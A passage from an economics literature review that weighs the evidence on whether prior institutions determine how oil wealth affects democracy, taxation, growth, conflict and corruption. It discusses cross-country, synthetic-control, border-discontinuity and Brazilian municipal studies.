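The tax share can fall even when tax revenue does not, because oil also raises GDP. In the weakly constrained group, one per cent more oil reduces the tax share by 0.11 per cent but raises GDP per person by 0.15 per cent. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that tax revenue per person rose slightly. These governments seem to have kept their existing taxes but failed to expand them in line with the economy. The delay claim can mean either that oil stops new institutions from forming or that it destroys old ones, and this pattern fits the first reading better.

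Income in the weakly constrained group rose at least as much as in the other group, and its manufacturing grew almost as much as its GDP. This counts against the conditioning claim, since Mehlum and colleagues' regression implies that weak institutions turn oil into an economic loss in most countries. Cassidy thinks the weakly constrained countries gained this much because they started out poor and had more to gain, so he does not conclude that weak institutions helped. Separating the effect of institutions from that of initial poverty would require countries that differ in only one of the two, and his data don't include such a comparison.

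Theory also predicted that corruption and conflict would depend on institutions. Oil had no significant effect on corruption in either group. Internal conflict and purges rose significantly only in the weakly constrained group, but again Cassidy could not show that the groups differed, and he reads this as little support for the theory. When the outcome is democracy or taxes, he treats the same pattern as suggestive evidence, so the results for all four outcomes probably deserve the same weight. The tax estimates point against Besley and Persson's prediction that cohesive states would cut their investment in taxation the most.

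Cassidy calls the whole comparison suggestive, which seems right. Geology may distribute oil almost at random, but constraints on the executive weren't randomly assigned across countries, and neither were institutions across Brazil's municipalities.

### Building a comparison country

Another approach, the *synthetic control* method, studies one country at a time. The researcher compares that country with a weighted average of other countries, choosing the weights so that the average resembles it before some event, and then checks whether the two diverge afterwards.

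Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, use synthetic controls to study oil producers in the developing world. Their synthetic Colombia is 88 per cent Spain, with small shares of Zambia, Tanzania and Nepal. To judge whether a gap between a real country and its synthetic version could be due to chance, they repeat the comparison for each country in the comparison pool, as if it had had the same event in the same year. Colombia's gap is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than most of the gaps found this way.

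They started with fifteen countries and dropped Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand because no mixture resembled them closely enough. The remaining twelve had these results:

| Result | Countries |
|---|---|
| Lasting loss of democracy | Cameroon, Chad, Kazakhstan, Republic of Congo, Sudan, Viet Nam |
| Loss for about ten years | Brazil |
| No clear effect | Mexico, Tunisia |
| No effect, and very democratic beforehand | Colombia, India |
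| Apparent gain | Gabon |

Masi and Ricciuti attribute Gabon's gain to political reforms that followed protests in 1990. On average, democracy was 8 per cent lower than in the synthetic countries used for comparison. Only Colombia and India scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 before oil, from which Masi and Ricciuti conclude that strong democracies are safe.

Two countries are weak evidence for such a conclusion. Five of the twelve countries escaped a clear loss, and if losses were unrelated to prior democracy, both strong democracies would still be among those five 15 per cent of the time. Malaysia, which averaged 0.85 before the event, would have been another useful case, but it was one of the three countries without a good match.

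Some of the remaining matches are also odd. Synthetic India is 52 per cent Japan and 43 per cent Costa Rica. It reproduces India's democracy score almost exactly, but it is more than five times as rich as India, and farming makes up 13 per cent of its economy instead of 43. More than a third of synthetic Viet Nam is Bulgaria, which held free elections after communism collapsed in eastern Europe. Viet Nam's Communist Party stayed in power, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with oil. Brazil's loss becomes a gain if Portugal, which democratised in the 1970s, is left out of the mixture.

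The larger problem for the question of timing is that Masi and Ricciuti use the year in which oil discoveries peaked as their event. They expect rulers to tighten their grip once they see that the remaining oil is limited. They measure prior democracy over the ten years before this peak, which can be long after production began. Colombia's discoveries peaked in 1992, but it had produced oil since 1918, according to *Why do some oil-producing countries succeed in democracy while others fail?* (Omgba, 2014). Mexico had produced oil for 76 years before its peak. The result is therefore about democracies that had already been producing oil for some time. For six countries, Masi and Ricciuti also tried the year of the first giant discovery, but Brazil's democracy score had begun to fall two years before it.

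### Discoveries, price booms and conflict

Two other studies found a split like Cassidy's. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) found that discoveries slowed the move to democracy in countries that were undemocratic when they found oil, but had no such effect in democracies. Tsui also dates discovery by the peak year, so he rates how democratic many countries were after they had already found some oil. His instrument is the estimated amount of oil originally in the ground, which depends partly on how hard companies have looked. Cassidy reran his own analysis with Tsui's instrument and reached the same broad conclusions, though the estimated harm was usually smaller.

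In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (2016), Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei used changes in the world price of a country's main export to study windfalls. Price booms made autocracies more autocratic, except for the most entrenched ones, and left democracies unchanged. Caselli and Tesei classified each country by its regime around the time of the price change. This is a sensible way to study sudden gains, but a country may have been exporting the same commodity for fifty years by then, and those exports may have helped produce the regime.

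Results from three methods with different weaknesses all suggest that resource wealth does more political harm in undemocratic countries, which makes the pattern more believable than Cassidy's split alone does. But the pattern is in democracy scores, and there is a simpler explanation for it. Many autocracies became democratic after 1970, and oil could prevent or delay that change only in countries that were not yet democratic.

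Brock Smith's results on income in *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2015) are in the same direction as Cassidy's. He compared countries before and after major resource discoveries since 1950 and found that income per person rose and stayed higher. The gains were concentrated outside the rich countries of the OECD. His main estimates are averages, so they cannot show whether prior institutions mattered. But an average gain across poorer countries, many of them badly governed, is hard to reconcile with a threshold that only 15 of 87 countries reach.

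Oil's effect on conflict is more disputed. Yu-Hsiang Lei and Guy Michaels, in *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?* (2014), found that a giant discovery raised the likelihood of internal armed conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points within four to eight years. The increase was especially large in countries that had had a conflict or a coup in the ten years before the discovery. This comparison uses conditions that existed before the discovery, as a test of earlier institutions should, but a history of violence is only a rough sign of weak institutions.

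A year earlier, Anca Cotet and Tsui's *Oil and Conflict* had found little robust evidence that discoveries cause political violence, though undemocratic governments did spend more on their armies afterwards. Part of the disagreement with Lei and Michaels may come from the data. As Masi and Ricciuti explain, Cotet and Tsui count only oil and add up a country's discoveries around the peak year, while Lei and Michaels use the largest single find and include gas. The correlation between the two measures is only about 0.55. Both results may also be right, if rulers who buy more weapons deter some of the revolts that oil would otherwise encourage.

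### Oil before or after independence

All of these studies sort countries by how good their institutions were. Omgba (2016), in *On the mobilization of domestic resources in oil countries*, instead tests the order of events. He counts the years from independence to first oil production in 31 oil countries. The number is negative if production began under colonial rule.

He argues that colonies built different states depending on what they exported. Plantations spread over large areas, so the colonial government had to send officials into the countryside. Oil came from a few sites that a company could run almost alone. A country that started with oil therefore inherited a thin administration and an elite with no reason to tax anyone. If he is right, countries where oil came long after independence should collect more non-oil tax today.

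Countries with more years between independence and first oil collected more non-oil tax between 2001 and 2010, but the difference is small. Each additional year is associated with 0.0107 percentage points of GDP more in non-oil tax, so fifty years corresponds to about half a point. When Omgba controls for resource revenue and income per person, the coefficient falls to 0.0082, or about 0.4 points over fifty years.

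Omgba opens by comparing Cameroon, which collected 12 per cent of GDP in non-oil tax in 2010, with Angola, which collected 7 per cent. Cameroon began producing oil 18 years after independence and Angola 19 years before it. This 37-year difference in timing accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the 5-point gap in tax collection. Angola also fought a civil war from 1975 to 2002, which is a more obvious reason for its low tax collection.

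A simpler comparison gives a much larger effect. Countries that produced oil before independence collect 4.5 points of GDP less than the others. With the same two controls, the gap falls to 3.8 points and is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than most researchers accept. If the gap is real, it is still large for states that collect around 10 per cent of GDP.

The two estimates are hard to reconcile, probably because of Thailand. Omgba's data date Thai independence to 1238, when a medieval kingdom was founded, and first oil to 1959, a gap of 721 years. Omgba gives dates for 28 of the 31 countries in the tax study, and the next longest gap among those 28 is Brazil's, at 118 years. Thailand alone accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in the gap, so a straight line fitted to the data has to pass close to Thailand.

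Without Thailand, the line might well be steeper. The other countries that waited until after independence have values about 90 years higher, on average, than those that did not. A gap of 4.5 points over 90 years is 0.05 points a year, about five times Omgba's estimate, and fifty years would then correspond to a difference of 2.5 points. Omgba's outlier check in the tax study removes the United States, Canada and Australia but keeps Thailand. His earlier paper, on democracy, reports that dropping Thailand and Oman makes no difference, but that does not establish whether the same is true of taxes.

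Independence is also a poor measure of when a country built its state:

- Yemen's date is 1990, when its northern and southern halves merged. Both had governments before that.
- Kazakhstan's date is 1991, when it left the Soviet Union, which had administered it closely for decades.
- Saudi Arabia counts as a country where the state came first, because its kingdom dates from 1932 and its oil from 1938. Six years is very little time to build a tax administration.

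Apart from Thailand's, the seven highest values among those 28 countries all belong to Latin American states, which became independent early in the nineteenth century. The lowest include Brunei, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The variable may therefore reflect other differences between Latin America and other oil producers. This concern is partly eased by the fact that the timing coefficient hardly changes when Omgba controls for the share of European settlers in 1900, latitude and legal origin. But the share of the variation in taxes that he can explain rises from 9 to 40 per cent, so the history of settlement seems to matter far more than the date of first oil.

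Long independence does not guarantee a capable state either. Venezuela had been independent for 106 years when it began producing oil in 1917, and regional strongmen had spent much of that time fighting each other for control of the country. To test the order of events properly, a researcher would need to know what each state could do just before the oil came, such as how many tax officials it employed and how much of the country they reached.

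## Evidence that institutions and oil wealth shape each other

A country has oil revenue only if someone has looked for oil there, found it and judged it worth pumping. Each of these steps depends partly on how the country is governed, so oil revenue is not randomly distributed across countries. Cassidy used sedimentary basins to address this problem. In studies without a similar method, the bias can make oil's effects look either better or worse than they are.

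### Drilling on either side of a border

*Institutions and the Location of Oil Exploration* (Cust and Harding, 2020) finds that oil companies drilled more than twice as much on the side of a national border with better political institutions. The study compares land close to the border because rock formations continue across it, so both sides should on average have similar amounts of oil. It covers 88 countries and uses only borders that had not moved since 1965. It ranks the two countries at each border by the quality of their institutions in 1965 or earlier, then counts the exploration wells that companies drilled nearby between 1966 and 2010. This is a *regression discontinuity* design, which looks for a sudden jump in drilling at the border, where geology and climate change only gradually.

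The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. In a draft of the same study, Cust and Harding (2017) put the increase at 36 per cent, from 4.1 wells to 5.6 in each strip of land 100 metres wide, while other economists cite 95 per cent. The draft's main estimates leave out strips with no wells, so they don't count places that companies avoided completely.

The draft also has several checks on whether the better-governed side had geology more favourable to oil. Oil-bearing basins were equally common on both sides, and a well was equally likely to find oil on either side. The result also holds for African borders alone and for borders already in place in 1925. But when a deposit lies under a border, companies may race to drill it before those on the other side do, so the effect measured at borders may overstate the effect elsewhere.

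Companies' fear of bad government is only part of the explanation, because governments also decide how much drilling to allow. From 1938 to 2013, Mexico banned foreign companies from drilling, and Cust and Harding think this may help explain why wells in the Gulf of Mexico are so unevenly divided between the Mexican and American sides.

Geology still matters a great deal. Cust and Harding's slides, *Institutions & Oil Exploration*, give estimates of known underground wealth per square kilometre: $23,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, $114,000 in the rich countries of the OECD and $361,000 in the Middle East and North Africa. More thorough exploration could explain much of the gap between Africa and the OECD, but good institutions probably don't explain the Middle East's lead.

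The United States is the best-known historical example of a country that made itself rich in resources. It became the world's leading mineral producer between 1870 and 1910. In *Increasing Returns and the Genesis of American Resource Abundance*, David and Wright (1997) argue that it exploited its deposits far more fully than other countries did, across almost every industrial mineral, rather than simply having more minerals in the ground. In an earlier version, *The Origins of American Resource Abundance* (1996), they trace this to changes in law, technology and business organisation as industrial demand grew. David also told Stanford University's news service that the more people search and mine in an area, the more they discover there, at least for a time.

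If David and Wright are correct, America's laws and skills produced both its mineral output and much of its wealth. An economist looking at the country in 1910 might have given minerals too much credit for that wealth.

### Which way the bias runs

Suppose two countries have identical geology. The first has good courts and would collect 25 per cent of GDP in tax without oil. The second has bad courts and would collect 15 per cent. Companies drill only in the first, and the oil lowers its tax share by 4 points, to 21 per cent. A researcher who compares the two finds that the oil country's tax share is 6 points higher and concludes that oil helps. When a study measures oil by production or discoveries, where companies choose to drill can therefore hide the harm that oil does.

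The bias can also affect studies that compare a country before and after a discovery. A government that reforms its courts may attract both drilling and other investment. The researcher would then credit oil with growth that the reform produced. Some of the income gains that Brock Smith found after discoveries could have come from such reforms.

Measuring oil as a share of the economy creates the opposite problem. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil, but one earns $90 billion from everything else and the other only $15 billion, because its courts are too weak to enforce contracts. Oil is 10 per cent of the first economy and 40 per cent of the second. The more oil-dependent country is poorer and worse governed, even if oil did it no harm.

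Mehlum and colleagues used a share of this kind, primary exports relative to national income in 1970, and the measure may have helped create their main result. In a country with weak institutions, a high share can mean that the rest of the economy is failing, and such a country will probably continue to grow slowly. In a well-governed country, a high share is more likely to mean only that resources are abundant. A regression could then show that resources do more damage under weak institutions even if the institutions alone caused the damage.

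### Two centuries of data

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid such biases in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing each country with itself over time, using data back to 1800. They first graphed resource income and democracy scores for 53 countries that relied on resources. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014), which later reanalysed the data, summarises what those graphs showed. In eight countries democracy tended to be lower when resource income was higher, as the resource curse predicts. In 19 the two rose and fell together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern.

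Haber and Menaldo also ran regressions on 163 countries to predict the yearly change in a country's Polity score (rescaled to run from 0 to 100) from its oil income and its score the year before. They held constant other influences such as income, civil war and the spread of democracy in the region. An extra $1,000 of oil income per person raised the score by 0.055 points in the following year. In this model, 8.7 per cent of any gap between a country's score and its long-run level closes each year, so the total effect levels off at 0.055 / 0.087, or about 0.6 points. The effect is tiny, but it is positive, whereas a resource curse would lower the score. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no curse.

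Andersen and Ross object that most of those two centuries contain almost no information about oil. No country produced $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Outside the West, foreign companies kept most of the rent from oil until the late 1960s. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or nationalised the industry, and seizures peaked between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil helps rulers by giving them money to spend, it should have helped them much more after this change.

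Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they compared how often countries became democratic before and after 1980:

| Annual chance of becoming democratic | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries producing over $100 of oil per person | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| All other countries | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Countries producing over $500 of oil per person | 1.90% | 0.74% |
| All other countries | 1.66% | 3.51% |

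After 1980, the rate at which dictatorships became democratic hardly changed for oil producers above the $100 threshold, but more than doubled for the rest. At the later rates, 56 per cent of dictatorships below the threshold would become democratic at some point in 22 years, but only 29 per cent of those above it. This looks like oil preventing new institutions from forming, which is one of the two readings of the delay claim. The difference in rates also explains how Haber and Menaldo could see many oil countries become more democratic and find no curse, even though countries without oil had moved further.

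Andersen and Ross then reran the regression and allowed oil's effect to change after a chosen year. The later effect is negative but not statistically significant with a break in 1980. It is negative and significant with any of the break years they tried from 1982 to 1990, and largest with 1984. The effect is several times larger when oil is given five years to affect democracy instead of one, which is plausible because political institutions change slowly.

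In a related model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person, a typical difference in the data, lowers the democracy score over five years by 1 point with a break in 1980 and by 4.7 points with a break in 1984. About 60 per cent of any change in the score carries over into the next five years, so the effects of lasting oil income accumulate to roughly 2.5 and 12 points. The accepted manuscript gives long-run effects of 0.6 and 2.9 points, smaller than the five-year effects, but this appears to be a slip.

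The result grows almost fivefold when the break moves by four years, so the timing needs a good explanation. Nationalisation is a reasonable one, since governments often took five or ten years to gain full control. But Andersen and Ross lack reliable data on when this happened in each country, and they say they cannot prove the connection. In the early 1980s, democracy also began to spread quickly among countries without oil, so oil may have protected dictators just as well in 1960, when fewer of them were in danger.

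Andersen and Ross's complaint that Haber and Menaldo had no control group is fair for the 53 graphs but less so for the regressions, which include countries without oil. Haber and Menaldo also compared oil countries with neighbours that did not rely on resources. When Andersen and Ross reran that comparison in four ways, the effect of oil changed for the worse after 1980 in all four, significantly in three. The political scientist Lall later repeated the analysis, filling in missing data with estimates, and the results again supported Andersen and Ross. They have the better case on the narrow question of what these data show.

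If they are right about the cause too, the windfall in many countries began when the government gained control of the rent, which could be decades after production started. This makes Cassidy's scores for 1950 to 1965 more useful as a measure of institutions before the windfall, because although ten of his countries already produced a lot of oil in 1950, their governments did not yet receive most of the profit. The harm may also be reversible, since Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, report that governments become more democratic as oil production falls.

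### Weak states that fall back on oil

Menaldo's later book *The Institutions Curse* goes further and argues that weak institutions lead a country to rely on oil. This reverses the usual account, in which oil weakens institutions. In Menaldo's account, a government that cannot support a modern, diversified economy develops its natural resources as a "default sector". Observers then see oil, poverty and dictatorship together and blame the oil. Menaldo thinks that weak states are better off with oil, because it can help them build state capacity, industry and even democracy.

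This seems to contradict Cust and Harding, who find that weak institutions reduce exploration. But a country can find little oil and still rely on it heavily if it produces little else. Weak governments may also pump faster once they find oil, as the insecure politician does in Robinson and colleagues' model. Cust and Harding count exploration wells, not barrels produced, so their results do not rule out faster pumping. If it outweighs the companies' caution about exploring, even studies based on production will exaggerate the harm from oil.

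Cassidy's results partly test Menaldo's argument. They support it on income, since countries with weak constraints gained at least as much from oil as other countries did. But non-resource taxes in those same countries did not keep up with the economy, which gives little support to the idea that oil built up their tax offices.

Menaldo's account is also compatible with Wiens's theory that a ruler with oil money has no reason to accept new limits on his power. A country might come to rely on oil because its institutions are weak, and then keep weak institutions because it relies on oil. Only the second effect means that reformers have to act before the country comes to rely on oil.

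### States that exist because of oil

All of these studies take the list of countries as given, but Smith and Waldner argue that oil helped determine which countries are on it. On their account, the political resource curse is almost entirely confined to the oil-rich monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and the small monarchies on the peninsula's eastern shore are in the data partly because they had oil.

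Mukoyama (2024) argues in *Fueling Sovereignty* that Qatar, Bahrain and Brunei could resist being merged into larger states because they had produced oil as British protectorates. Each already had its own ruler and its own treaty with Britain, and oil gave the ruler money and made Britain keener to protect him. According to the book, the roughly 700 colonies, protectorates and other dependencies that existed at the height of colonialism became fewer than 150 states. Britain in particular tried to merge small territories because it doubted that they could survive alone. Of its nine protectorates in the lower Gulf, seven formed the United Arab Emirates in 1971, while Qatar and Bahrain became separate states. On Borneo, Sarawak and North Borneo joined Malaysia in 1963, but Brunei refused and became independent in 1984.

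A hypothetical example shows how this biases the data. Suppose eight sheikhdoms will all remain absolute monarchies whether or not they have oil. The four with oil become independent, and a large neighbouring republic absorbs the other four. A researcher then finds four oil states, all dictatorships, and no sheikhdom without oil to compare them with. Many of the remaining countries without oil are democracies, so oil appears to cause dictatorship, even though it did not change how any sheikhdom was governed. When Smith and Waldner correct for this *survivorship bias*, they find no evidence of a political resource curse.

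The bias could be large in Andersen and Ross's comparison. Six of the eleven countries that produced more than $500 of oil per person in 1970 were monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and the contrast after 1980 is sharpest at that threshold. Comparing each country with itself over time does not remove the bias, because a monarchy that would never have democratised still falls behind when the rest of the world democratises.

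Removing these states from the data also creates a problem, because oil may have preserved their monarchies as well as the states themselves. According to Mukoyama, rulers used oil revenue to strengthen their hold on power. *Colonial origins of the resource curse*, a study of Brunei, also links oil to both the country's sovereignty and its authoritarian government. Without oil, Brunei's people would probably have lived in a Malaysian state, so comparing Brunei with an imagined independent Brunei without oil misses part of oil's effect on them.

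The Gulf could also be an example of the conditioning claim. Smith and Waldner point out in their review of early research on the region that the Arabian Peninsula had no substantial state structures before the middle of the twentieth century. If the curse is found only there, it might be because the curse occurs where oil arrives before the state. But the region's monarchies have so much else in common, including tribal societies and British protection, that data from the Gulf alone cannot show whether this explanation is right.

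Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, those in Southeast Asia have split between new democracies and lasting dictatorships, and most in Africa made some progress toward democracy before stalling. Smith and Waldner attribute these differences to political institutions and to the groups that supported each regime, and they do not regard either as wholly a product of oil. They reject a general resource curse but accept that oil's effects depend on institutions.

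### What remains of the conditioning claim

The claim is weakest for economic growth. The classic evidence is Mehlum and colleagues' regression, which relies on late institutional ratings and on a measure of resources that rises when the rest of an economy does badly. Cassidy's results on income avoid both problems and suggest the opposite. Countries with weak institutions may still waste much of a windfall, but little evidence remains that it usually leaves them worse off.

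The evidence that oil slowed political change in dictatorships after about 1980 is fairly good, but much of it may come from the Gulf and its neighbours. Cassidy's estimate for democracy weakens when he controls for countries' Muslim populations, as one would expect if that region accounted for the result. But the six countries where Masi and Ricciuti found lasting losses of democracy are all outside the Gulf, so the Gulf probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

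The claim is best supported for taxation. Cassidy's estimate of the overall effect on taxes holds after the same adjustment, and the estimated fall is much larger in countries that had weak constraints before 1966. Qatar, Bahrain and Brunei, the clearest cases of survivorship bias, cannot have produced this gap because they became independent too late to have a score for those years. But the gap could still be due to chance, and the sample is too small to rule that out, however carefully a study accounts for where oil comes from.

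Cust and Harding's finding also complicates acting on the conditioning claim. A country that improves its institutions before it finds oil will probably attract more drilling, and so receive a larger windfall. In Mehlum and colleagues' model, a larger windfall requires better institutions to keep entrepreneurs from becoming grabbers. Reform would then both improve the country's institutions and raise the quality they need to reach. To separate these effects, a researcher needs windfalls whose size does not depend on the quality of the government that receives them, such as the royalties that Brazil's federal formula sends to its coastal towns.

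## Comparisons of towns and districts

Petrobras, the oil company controlled by Brazil's federal government, chooses where to drill off the coast, and a 1997 law divides the royalties among towns. A town therefore cannot attract more oil money by being well governed, whereas a country can. The towns also share a constitution and a national government, so they don't differ in many of the ways that Norway and Nigeria do.

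### How the formula divides the money

Bhavnani and colleagues explain that the royalty on an offshore field has two parts. The first is 5 per cent of the value of the oil and gas, and municipalities receive 30 per cent of this part. Most of their share goes to municipalities near the field, in proportion to population, and the rest goes to their neighbours and to places that pipelines cross. The second part is any royalty above 5 per cent, and municipalities that face the field receive 22.5 per cent of it. Officials determine which municipalities face the field by drawing lines out to sea from each one's coast and measuring how much of the field lies between them.

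Suppose a field produces oil worth 1 billion reais in a year and pays a 10 per cent royalty, or 100 million reais. Municipalities get 15 million of the first 50 million, and those near the field share 9 million of that 15 million. Municipalities also get 11.25 million of the second 50 million. A town whose boundary lines enclose 40 per cent of the field receives 4.5 million of the 11.25 million, plus its share of the 9 million.

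Offshore royalties depend on the coastline and the world oil price, which mayors do not control, so the payments are close to random with respect to local politics. Offshore wells are also hundreds of miles out, and companies service them almost entirely from one port, Macaé, so the royalty is the only local effect for other towns. Erik Katovich's later study of Brazilian towns after uncertain oil discoveries supports this. Wells on land, however, also bring workers and business. Bhavnani and colleagues therefore use the offshore royalties that the formula predicts as an instrument for each town's total royalties.

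However, Caselli and Michaels (2013) warn in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* that royalties depend not only on geography but also on a town's population and on whether it hosts pipelines or storage sites, both of which may reflect local conditions. Bhavnani and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each municipality with itself over several elections. They also checked whether seven characteristics from 2000 or earlier were related to the royalties that municipalities received in 2012. Only population was, as expected, since the formula allocates more to larger populations.

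### Re-election where tax collection was weak or strong

The study covers 939 coastal municipalities and the mayoral elections of 2000, 2004, 2008 and 2012. It measures institutional strength by the tax each municipality collected in 2000 as a share of local GDP. The three taxes Brazilian municipalities may levy are on urban property, services and real estate sales.

Incumbents won re-election 30 per cent of the time, including elections in which the two-term limit barred them from standing. The table shows how many percentage points royalties add to that rate, calculated from the study's coefficients.

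| Tax collection in 2000 | Royalties rise by one standard deviation | Royalties triple |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | +6.5 | +1.6 |
| Average | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| One standard deviation above average | +0.1 | 0.0 |

Bhavnani and colleagues emphasise the first column, but the second is closer to what a typical town experienced after 2003. Royalties vary so much between municipalities that one standard deviation is about a 78-fold increase.

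The effect is statistically significant in municipalities that collected less than about 4 per cent of GDP in tax, which is roughly 60 per cent of them. The difference between weak and strong municipalities is also significant but imprecise. In the first column it is 6.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from less than 1 point to 12. With royalties per resident instead of total royalties, the difference has the same sign but is no longer significant. Royalties per resident are arguably the better measure of a windfall, because 10 million reais matters more to a town of 5,000 people than to a city.

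### What the tax measure captures

Bhavnani and colleagues chose tax collection in 2000 as their measure of institutions before the windfall. But the royalty law dates from 1997 and their royalty data begin in 1999, so some towns already had oil money by then. Still, most of the growth in royalties came later, and tax collection in 2000 was unrelated to the royalties that municipalities received in 2012. The timing is therefore much better than in the cross-country studies that use ratings from decades after the first oil.

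A harder problem is that tax collection may not measure the institutions the theory is about, which are councils, courts and auditors that can catch a mayor misusing money. Municipalities that collected more tax were more likely to have citizens' councils overseeing schools, public security and urban planning, but tax collection explains only 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in whether a town had each council. The researchers also counted the councils directly and found that royalties helped incumbents less where there were more councils. That result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the earliest council data are from 2005 to 2008, well into the boom.

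Tax collection could also reflect income or education. A poor rural town has little urban property and few services to tax, however honest its officials are. When Bhavnani and colleagues replaced tax collection with GDP per person, royalties again appeared to help incumbents less in richer towns, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that income is not the whole explanation, but does not rule income out.

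They also added literacy, poverty, inequality and other characteristics to the analysis, and the result barely changed. But they allowed these characteristics to alter only the trend in re-election over time. Suppose that royalties win more votes where few people can read, because a job at the town hall is worth more to someone with few alternatives. Those towns probably collect little tax as well, so weak institutions would appear to cause the effect, and the added controls would not correct this. To rule this out, they would need to let the effect of royalties itself vary with literacy and income as well as with taxes.

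### How mayors may have used the money

If mayors use royalties to buy support, hiring and campaigning should increase in weak municipalities when royalties rise. Bhavnani and colleagues tested for several such effects.

| Outcome | Effect of royalties where tax collection is lowest | Smaller effect where tax collection is higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative spending per person | +0.53% for 10% more royalties | Yes |
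| Municipal employees per person | +0.25% for 10% more royalties | Yes, at the 10 per cent level |
| Campaign spending by the mayor's party | +0.7% for 10% more royalties, at the 10 per cent level | Not clearly |
| Turnout | +1.5 points for one standard deviation more royalties | Yes |

The employment effect is small. A town hall with 1,000 employees would hire two or three more people after a 10 per cent rise in royalties. Still, the pattern resembles the patronage in Robinson and colleagues' model. Spending on health and education did not rise faster in weak municipalities, so better services probably do not explain why their mayors did well.

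A 2010 survey of 885 people is consistent with this but adds little evidence. In municipalities with weak institutions, people were more likely to report being offered goods or favours for their vote where royalties were higher. But the survey also implies that half a standard deviation more royalties raises turnout by 36 percentage points, while the official results imply an increase of less than one point.

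None of these measures is direct evidence of mayors buying votes. A badly staffed town hall may simply need more clerks. Re-election is also not clearly a sign of harm, because Brazilian mayors lose office unusually often, and Bhavnani and colleagues acknowledge that a larger advantage for incumbents might be desirable there.

### Corruption and larger federal transfers

Evidence of actual wrongdoing comes from a different windfall, the automatic transfers that Brazil's federal government sends to municipalities. These supply about 40 per cent of the revenue of smaller towns, and the amount jumps when a town's population passes certain thresholds, the first at 10,189 people. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) compares towns just below and just above seven of these thresholds, since such towns should otherwise be alike. Some towns received the amount for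 the wrong bracket, so the paper uses the transfer each town was due, based on its population, as an instrument for the transfer it received.

They measured corruption with federal audits of towns that officials chose by lottery. Auditors found some irregularity under 79 per cent of mayors and serious violations, such as rigged contracts, under 46 per cent. The study estimates that 10 per cent more in transfers:

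- raises the share of mayors with serious violations by 7.3 percentage points;
- lowers the share of challengers with a college degree by 2.7 points;
- raises the incumbent's chance of re-election by 4 points.

Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters see the quality of public services but not what the mayor steals. In a bigger budget, each stolen real makes less difference to what voters conclude about the mayor's ability, so theft loses the mayor fewer votes. The chance to steal more also attracts worse candidates, who are easier to beat. To test the first part of the model, they compared mayors whose audits came out before an election with those whose audits came out afterwards. Exposure before the vote reduced mayors' chances of re-election, but by less where transfers were larger.

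They do not sort towns by the strength of their institutions, so most of their results concern the average effect of a windfall. Their closest test of the conditioning claim examines whether good challengers restrain mayors. Transfers increased corruption less where challengers had more schooling, but one standard deviation more schooling reduced the effect by only 7 or 8 per cent. They also let the effect of transfers vary with local income, literacy and urbanisation in this test, the kind of check the royalty study lacks.

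The two studies have different findings on challengers. Bhavnani and colleagues found that royalties had no effect on challengers' education or occupations, even in weak municipalities. The findings may differ because candidates can count on federal transfers continuing, while royalties rise and fall with the oil price. But *The Effect of Oil Windfalls on Corruption* (Baragwanath Vogel, 2020) presents a model in which volatile royalties also draw corrupt candidates into politics, so theory does not settle whether volatility explains the difference.

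### How much reached residents

Caselli and Michaels studied what residents gained from the oil by comparing 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had none. They used boundaries close to those of 1970 because many municipalities had since split, perhaps partly to gain more royalties. After adjusting for geography, they found that the two groups looked alike in 1970, before the offshore discoveries.

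By 2000 the oil areas had more revenue, and their governments reported spending more on housing, education, health, transport and payments to households. But surveys and administrative records showed that some services had improved only slightly, some had not changed and a few had become slightly worse, while household income had hardly risen. The population had not grown faster than elsewhere, so the benefits had not been spread among more people. Caselli and Michaels call the gap between reported spending and results "missing money" and suspect embezzlement, though their evidence is circumstantial. In an earlier version, Caselli and Michaels (2009) used media and federal police reports to show that alleged illegal activity involving mayors was more common where oil output was very large.

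Inside Climate News' *‘Where’s the Money Going?’* reports similar problems in Presidente Kennedy and Campos dos Goytacazes, which have received billions in royalties but still have poor sanitation, health care and schools, and have had corruption scandals.

A town can waste a windfall without being harmed by it. Residents of the oil areas were on the whole no worse off than their neighbours, which fits the cross-country evidence that oil seldom makes a country poorer. Some windfalls are also put to good use. Stephan Litschig, whose research is cited by both Caselli and Michaels and Brollo and colleagues, found that larger federal transfers in the 1980s increased spending on schools and improved education. Caselli and Michaels do not compare well-governed towns with badly governed ones, so their results cannot show whether better institutions would have kept the money from going missing.

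### Mines in 3,800 African districts

Hodler, Lechner and Raschky (2023), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse: New Insights from Causal Machine Learning*, compared better-governed and worse-governed places. They studied about 3,800 districts in 42 countries of sub-Saharan Africa from 1997 to 2013. Around 6 per cent of the districts had a mine. Few districts have reliable income data, so they measured economic development by the brightness of lights at night in satellite images. They also recorded whether each district had any violent conflict in a given year.

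Their method, a *causal forest*, averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree splits the districts into smaller and smaller groups that are similar in traits such as climate, population and distance from the capital. The researchers then compare districts with and without mines within each final group. A single tree is unreliable because one odd early split affects all the later ones, so they build many trees with some randomness in each. The averaged results estimate the effect of mines in every district. The researchers can then average these effects separately for countries with good and bad institutions, without assuming that the effect changes in a straight line as institutions improve.

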